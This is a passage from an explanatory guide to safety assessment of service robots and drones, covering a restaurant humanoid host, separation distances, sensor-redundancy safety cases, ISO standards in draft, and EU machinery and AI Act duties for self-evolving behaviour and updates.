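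Bretin and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have behaved the same way around a real drone. Twenty-one said they would, and nine said they would have kept further away. The distance at which people feel comfortable is also a poor guide to their risk of injury, since these participants came closest to the drone when it was above eye level, where it could fall on their heads. A designer still has to calculate the protective separation distance from braking and reaction times, and should use the larger of that distance and the comfortable one.

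### Choices for a designer

Several of these findings lead to practical choices:

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery drone descends on a curve in front of the recipient | 41 of 45 people preferred it | It needs more clear space high up |
| It lowers packages on a cable | The propellers stay well above people | Wind can swing the package, and the cable can catch |
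| The museum drone flies at about 2 metres | It is above most people's eyes, and a fall onto a head 1.7 metres up releases 3 joules instead of 8 from its maximum height | Tall visitors may have it at eye level, and evidence on comfort is mixed |
| It slows down near people | It needs less room to stop, and some studies found slower approaches more comfortable | At least one study found no effect on comfort, and tours take longer |
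| The host moves to one side early | People have time to choose the other side, even when distracted | It needs a wide enough aisle |

The museum can't adopt the distance of two metres, because its drone might then have nowhere to fly in a full gallery. With a distance of 1.2 metres, the circles around 20 visitors would cover at most 90 of the gallery's 200 square metres, so the drone could usually find a way through. Given its touring speed, delay and brakes, it would have to start reacting 1.67 metres from a visitor standing still to stop 1.2 metres away. Some visitors would probably still feel uncomfortable, so the museum should test this distance with its own drone, including its noise and wind, before it admits 20 people.

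### When a signal earns too much trust

The signals in the video study also changed when viewers said they would walk across the landing spot. Most said they would wait until the drone had left, but more were willing to cross earlier when there was a signal. The projection led the most people to say they would cross before the package had come down. The upward arrow at take-off encouraged people to approach, perhaps because they took it as an instruction to go ahead. Some intended to collect a package that wasn't theirs.

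The study recorded only what people said they would do and didn't vary the drone's reliability. But a projected circle doesn't make a drone less likely to fall. Suppose something falls on the landing spot in one delivery in 10,000, and somebody is crossing it at the critical moment in 2% of deliveries. The chance of hitting a person is then one in 500,000 per delivery. If a signal raises the share of deliveries with someone crossing to 10%, the chance rises to one in 100,000. The drone would have to become five times as reliable to cancel out the signal's effect.

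Legible movement can have the same effect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research in which legible movement increased people's trust and sense of safety. If the host swings clearly to the right, a guest may think the host has seen them, even if it would have taken the same path through an empty room.

The same software error can also make both a robot's behaviour and its signal wrong. When Amazon's drones switched off in mid-air over Oregon, their software had registered a landing. A display controlled by that software might have shown that a drone was on the ground while it was still 200 feet up.

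A designer can reduce this risk by telling people what to do as well as what the robot intends. Lingam and colleagues suggest projecting a cross when it isn't safe to approach. The drone could keep the cross visible until it has climbed away, so bystanders would have less reason to interpret an upward arrow as permission to approach. The host could have a light that comes on only when its software has detected a person ahead. Guests would still need to know that the light doesn't mean the robot will stop.

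The museum can test how much visitors rely on a signal by recreating its gallery in virtual reality. After a series of correct signals, the virtual drone would signal that it was staying put, but then move. If most participants step into its path, they are relying on the signal for their safety. The assessor should then treat the signal as a safety function and set a limit on how often it may be wrong.

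## Judging the safety case against standards and law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of the restaurant's robot host may have trials, force measurements, a safety filter and a few proofs, but each covers only part of the risk. An assessor has to judge whether together they support the claim that the robot is safe enough, and whether it meets the relevant standards and laws.

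### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose the developer claims that the host seriously injures fewer than one person per million hours in this restaurant. The developer divides this limit among the hazards, allowing 0.4 injuries for walking into people, 0.4 for falls and 0.2 for everything else, including hot food. The host now has a laser scanner as well as a camera. For walking into people, the safety case might look like this:

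| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The host seriously injures at most 0.4 people per million hours by walking into them |
| Argument | It stops if either the camera or the scanner detects someone ahead, and the two rarely miss the same person |
| Evidence | 3,000 varied stopping tests using only the camera and 1,500 using only the scanner, all without a failure |
| Assumptions | 20 people an hour step into its path, one missed person in 100 is seriously injured, and the sensors fail independently |

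A million hours contain 20 million encounters, so the claim allows the host to miss 40 people, or two per million encounters. By the rule of three, the camera tests show only that the camera misses at most one person in 1,000, which is 500 times too many. The scanner tests show that the scanner misses at most one in 500. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both miss the same person is at most

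$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{500} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The developer has therefore supported the claim with 4,500 tests instead of the 1.5 million that a single sensor would need. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with only about 90% confidence.

The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A child lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam and also unlike anyone in the camera's training images. If the scanner missed one in ten of the people the camera misses, the host would miss one person in 10,000, which is 50 times the claimed limit. The scanner tests should therefore concentrate on people the camera is likely to miss, such as those crouching or partly hidden by a tablecloth.

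### Questions that expose a weak case

A few questions can show whether the evidence supports the claim:

| Question | What the answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| Which software version did the developer test? | The tests used last year's camera network |
| Who took part in the tests? | Every participant was an adult standing upright |
| Who checks the assumptions in service? | Nobody has counted how many people step into the host's path |
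| Can one fault disable both sensors? | They share a computer |
| What happened after a failed test? | The developer started again and reported only the clean series |
| What would show that the claim is wrong? | The developer can't name anything |

A series of successful tests provides almost no evidence of reliability if the developer can start again after a failure. A host that stops only nine times in ten still has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row, so a developer who keeps trying will soon get ten passes. The assessor should ask for a record of every test, including those that the developer considers invalid.

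Some assumptions are easy to check. The assessor can sit in the restaurant on a Friday evening and count how many people step into the host's path. If the count is 60 an hour instead of the assumed 20, the estimated injury rate triples.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* describes a typical safety evaluation as a review of the design documents or source code followed by practical tests. The review reveals less when a neural network makes the decisions, so the practical tests matter more. Some of these tests should use situations that the developer hasn't seen.

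### Which standards fit the host

Standards help an assessor to judge which hazards a safety case should cover and what evidence is normal. An ISO standard usually starts as a working draft, then becomes a committee draft, an enquiry draft and a final draft before publication. Several of the texts that matter for humanoids were still at one of these stages in 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status | Fit for the host |
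|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published | Partial |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft, June 2026 | Best available |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published | Excludes service robots that the public can reach |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft, June 2026 | Covers only sites that exclude or restrict the public |
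| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft, April 2026 | Possibly useful later |

The second edition of ISO 13482 is the most relevant text, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. That September, a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reviewed five ISO texts intended for humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. The 2014 edition remains current until the new one appears in ISO's catalogue. Perlo and colleagues call the new text "ISO 13482:2025", so an assessor who finds that name on a data sheet should ask which draft the manufacturer used.

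The new edition sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on the reliability of safety functions. According to Perlo and colleagues, it emphasises reliable sensors, procedures for handling uncertainty, and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. The host's camera and scanner would suit that approach. However, the draft (ISO, 2024) contains no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic or carry people, so it would not cover how a pavement delivery robot should cross a street.

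The first part of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and the second covers its integration into a workplace, its operation and its maintenance (ISO, 2025). The 2011 edition required the same reliability, performance level d, for the safety functions of all robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the new edition sorts robots into two classes with different levels and leaves risk assessment to a general machinery standard. A humanoid that complies with ISO 10218 may be suitable for a factory, but compliance is little evidence that it is safe around toddlers in a restaurant.

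ISO 25785-1 covers robots that may become unstable without power, which is the host's most distinctive hazard. But ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, and refers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other places. The host is a balancing robot that works among the public, so its developer has to combine two drafts, neither written for exactly this case. ISO (2026) is preparing common requirements for industrial and service robots, which might eventually reduce such gaps.

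### What humanoid standards still lack

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and co-authors, 2025), a report by a humanoid study group at the engineering association IEEE, points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without having to balance. It identifies three main gaps: a shared way to classify robots, tests of stability, and guidance on how robots should interact with people. It also calls for an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people.

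The group recommends classifying robots by what they can do instead of how human they look. On one of its example scales, which covers movement, a robot bolted to the floor is level 0 and a mobile robot that stays upright when switched off is level 1. Robots that need active balance start at level 2, those that also step or jump are level 3, and those that can also support themselves by holding on to things with their limbs are level 4. Two humanoids with identical heads and arms could therefore be at levels 1 and 3, and an assessor would know that cutting power to the second is much more dangerous.

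The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of gravity is proportionally as high as the host's, its fall can release about 570 joules, nearly three times as much as the host's. The group warns that such a robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person under it.

Yet its table of uses rates physical safety in customer service and reception as manageable and lists excessive trust and privacy as the main risks there. The safety rating may be right for a robot on a stable wheeled base, but it seems optimistic for a two-legged host in a narrow aisle. An assessor of such a robot shouldn't accept the rating in place of evidence about falls.

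### Self-evolving behaviour in EU law

The main EU law for the host will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Sellers can continue to supply machines that were on the market under the old directive before that date.

Under the new regulation, manufacturers assess most machines themselves. But they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that governments have authorised to assess products, if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. In a complete machine, only that system needs this assessment. A notified body might therefore have to assess the camera network that stops the host without having to assess the host's arms.

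The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps learning in service. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a trained network with fixed parameters may also count if it responds flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing services, so it benefits from this reading. Still, a fixed network can miss a toddler just as easily as one that keeps learning. Before building the stop function around a network, a developer should ask a notified body and the national authority which reading they use.

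Robots with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying autonomy have to meet further requirements:

- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe.

A geofence can enforce limits on where a robot moves. The robot's task is harder to define if it accepts spoken requests, because "help the guests" could include moving someone's crutches. A short list of permitted tasks would give the assessor something to test.

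The regulation also requires such robots, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and communicate their planned actions to operators. It defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, which includes a waiter who starts the host robot but not a guest who meets it in the aisle. The developer still has to assess the risk to guests, so the robot may need to give them a clear signal too.

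National authorities can request source code or programming logic when they need it to check a machine. The regulation defines source code as software written so that people can understand it, and the millions of numbers in a neural network hardly fit that definition. An authority would learn more about the camera network from the test records and from experimenting with a copy of the robot.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

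The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to certain listed uses, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

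The amendment also means that most of these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including quality management, monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

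If the host also recognised guests' emotions from their faces, that function could be subject to the AI Act's own duties from December 2027. The developer may then face two sets of rules because of a feature the restaurant doesn't need.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change, warning that workers will lack specific AI protections until 2028 and that the Commission may weaken them in the transfer. The objection to the delay is weaker than it sounds, because the amendment postpones the AI Act's duties for other regulated products to the same date. Possible weakening is a stronger concern, since nobody yet knows exactly what the new machinery requirements will be.

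According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, AI counts as a "safety component" if its failure could endanger people, but not if it is used only for convenience or efficiency. The host's stop function clearly counts, and software that recommends desserts doesn't. The policy that chooses the host's path is harder to classify, because it is meant to guide guests but a mistake could hurt them. If the developer argues that the safety filter makes such mistakes harmless, the assessor would need strong evidence that the filter works.

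### Robots that fall between the rules

Different robots in the same building may come under different rules:

| Robot | Who assesses it in the EU | What remains unclear or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant host | The manufacturer, with a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | No published ISO standard is specific to balancing robots among the public |
| Pavement delivery robot | The same, unless it counts as a motor vehicle | The draft service-robot standard has no road-traffic requirements |
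| Home robot | Depends on whether it counts as a household appliance | The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances |
| Museum drone | Depends on how aviation and machinery law divide its hazards | The service-robot standard excludes flying robots |
| Robot built specifically for an amusement park | National rules | The Machinery Regulation excludes such equipment |

The regulation excludes aeronautical products only to the extent that aviation law already covers the same safety requirements. The museum should therefore ask the aviation and machinery authorities which of them is responsible for each hazard, such as a fall onto a visitor or a finger in a propeller. Otherwise, each may assume the other is checking it.

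Manufacturers can also show a robot at a trade fair before it meets the requirements. They must display a visible sign saying that it doesn't comply, and they must protect people during demonstrations. The protection matters more, because a sign wouldn't have protected the boy in Xinjiang from the robot's kick.

In the United States, the FAA is preparing a rule called Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which would replace a system of individual exemptions. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists requirements for remote identification, detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and certifying operators. The FAA had not issued the final rule by early December 2026. According to AVweb, the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December.

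The main dispute is about who must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some areas, though not near airports or over the densest populations. Many commenters said this would be confusing. The rule concerns collisions between aircraft, but Amazon's drones hit a crane, cables and a building. Whatever the FAA decides, an assessor still has to ask how a delivery drone avoids a wire above a backyard. Part 108 also doesn't apply to robots on the ground.

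### One update, step by step

Suppose the developer finds that hosts sometimes fail to recognise guests in wheelchairs, and trains a larger camera network. It recognises them better, but the host now takes 0.2 seconds to react instead of 0.1. The developer first has to work out which evidence the update invalidates:

| Evidence | What to do after the update |
|---|---|
| Arm weight and padding tests | Keep them, because the hardware is the same |
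| Scanner-only stopping tests | Keep them, but add people whom the new camera network misses |
| Camera-only stopping tests | Repeat them |
| Protective separation distance | Recalculate it |
| Safety filter | Check its assumptions about reaction time, then test it with the new network |
| Failure detector | Record new successful runs and reset the threshold |

The stopping tests might not reveal the slower reaction. At 0.8 metres a second, the host travels only 8 centimetres further before it brakes, so it still stops well short of someone one metre ahead. But the protective separation distance grows by 24 centimetres, from 1.44 to 1.68 metres, because a guest could also walk another 16 centimetres towards the host in the extra tenth of a second.

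*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) recommends verifying safety after any retraining and keeping separate safety rules that learning can't bypass. Keeping the scanner separate from the camera network reduces retesting, because the developer can keep the scanner's 1,500 tests after retraining that network. If one network processed both sensors, retraining it would invalidate all 4,500 tests.

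Regression tests come next, to check whether the update has broken anything that used to work. The developer can run the old and new networks on the same 10,000 recorded scenes. Suppose the old network misses 12 people and the new one misses six, but four of those six are children whom the old network detected. The update has halved the misses but made the host more dangerous for children. The developer should fix that before repeating the 3,000 camera tests, which take 50 hours at one a minute.

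The developer must also check whether the update needs new legal approval. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned update may not meet this definition, but the updated robot must still meet the safety requirements. If a notified body certified the old network, the developer should ask that body to review the new one before release.

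The restaurant could become responsible if it retrains the robot host itself. A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the assessment. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* warns that fine-tuning a model, or changing its intended purpose, may have this result. A private person who modifies a robot for personal use is exempt.

The developer then releases the update in stages to limit the harm a fault can do before somebody notices it. Suppose that, despite all the tests, the updated hosts miss one person in 1,000, and one missed person in 100 is seriously injured. If 1,000 updated hosts each encounter 200 people in a ten-hour day and nobody notices the problem, they will miss about 200 people and seriously injure about two. If only ten hosts receive the update, they will miss about two people, with a 2% chance of a serious injury.

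Ten hosts together have about 2,000 encounters a day. After 15 days without a miss, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the hosts miss at most one person in 10,000, and could extend the update to 100 hosts. But the camera network can't log the people it misses, so the developer needs the scanner, contact sensors or an overhead camera to find them. The developer also needs a rule that returns every updated host to the old version after a single miss.

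### Robots that learn in service

These steps assume that the developer controls when the software changes. If each host learns continuously, 1,000 hosts will soon be running 1,000 different versions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) concludes that there is no clear way to recertify such robots under current standards, no agreed way to audit their changes, and no clarity about who is responsible for harm from behaviour they develop themselves. It suggests approving each update instead of each action, and notes that changes outside a network's weights are easier to audit.

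*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar problem with the AI Act, whose assessments examine a system at one point in time. Under the act, later changes don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance. It remains unclear whether this exemption covers gradual drift that stays within known limits but can't be predicted in detail.

The restaurant can avoid most of this difficulty by switching off learning during service. The developer can instead train one new version on recordings the hosts collect, test it, and release it to the whole fleet in stages. The hosts will adapt more slowly to a new table layout, but an assessor will know which software each host is running.

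### Logs, reports and recalls

The Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software, covering five years after each upload. It allows this log and the one-year record of safety decisions to be used only to show authorities that a machine complies. The developer therefore needs separate operating logs to investigate near misses and improve the robot, with suitable protection for guests' privacy.

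A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine doesn't comply must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it supplied the machine. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured, whereas the US reporting rule for drones applies only after a serious injury or property damage.

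These duties apply to manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not to the restaurant, which is a user. A waiter who sees the robot nearly hit a child may tell only a manager. The purchase contract should therefore require the restaurant to report near misses to the manufacturer within a day. The robot could also have a button that saves the last minute of data.

Authorities can also order a recall when a machine meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The host's certificate therefore wouldn't protect its manufacturer if a new hazard appeared. Software companies also face more liability. Mondaq reports that the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI as products, and that EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

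### Proof before release or limited trials

Prather and Keller's group wants a common safety standard before humanoids work among untrained people, and the trade unions want binding rules. Both argue that people shouldn't discover a robot's limitations just before an accident. Their position is strongest for hazards that a developer can test without the public, because it is hard to justify discovering those in a full restaurant. For example, a developer can test how a robot falls by using a dummy.

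Supporters of limited trials can reply that some hazards appear only when people are present. No laboratory test will show, for example, how closely waiters follow the host after two months. The EU's Digital Omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, provided they set detailed conditions that protect people's health, safety and rights.

Social Europe reports that parts of the machinery industry have lobbied for simpler compliance. Manufacturers have a good argument where a rule assumes a fixed machine, for example if it requires an emergency stop to cut the power. The study group also warns that without suitable standards, humanoids will remain slow to spread and confined to tightly controlled places. However, where current technology cannot meet an objective of the Machinery Regulation, the regulation requires manufacturers only to come as close as possible.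 This flexibility leaves more to the assessor's judgement, which can make approval harder to predict.

The evidence needed depends on how many people a release will expose to the robot. Suppose tests show that the host misses at most one person in 10,000. A supervised trial of 100 hours would involve about 2,000 encounters and carry at most a 0.2% chance of a serious injury, even if the supervisor never intervened. At the same rate, 1,000 hosts working for a year would seriously injure 70 people. On this evidence, an assessor could reasonably reject the fleet but approve the trial, as long as guests know about the trial and can choose a table away from the robot.
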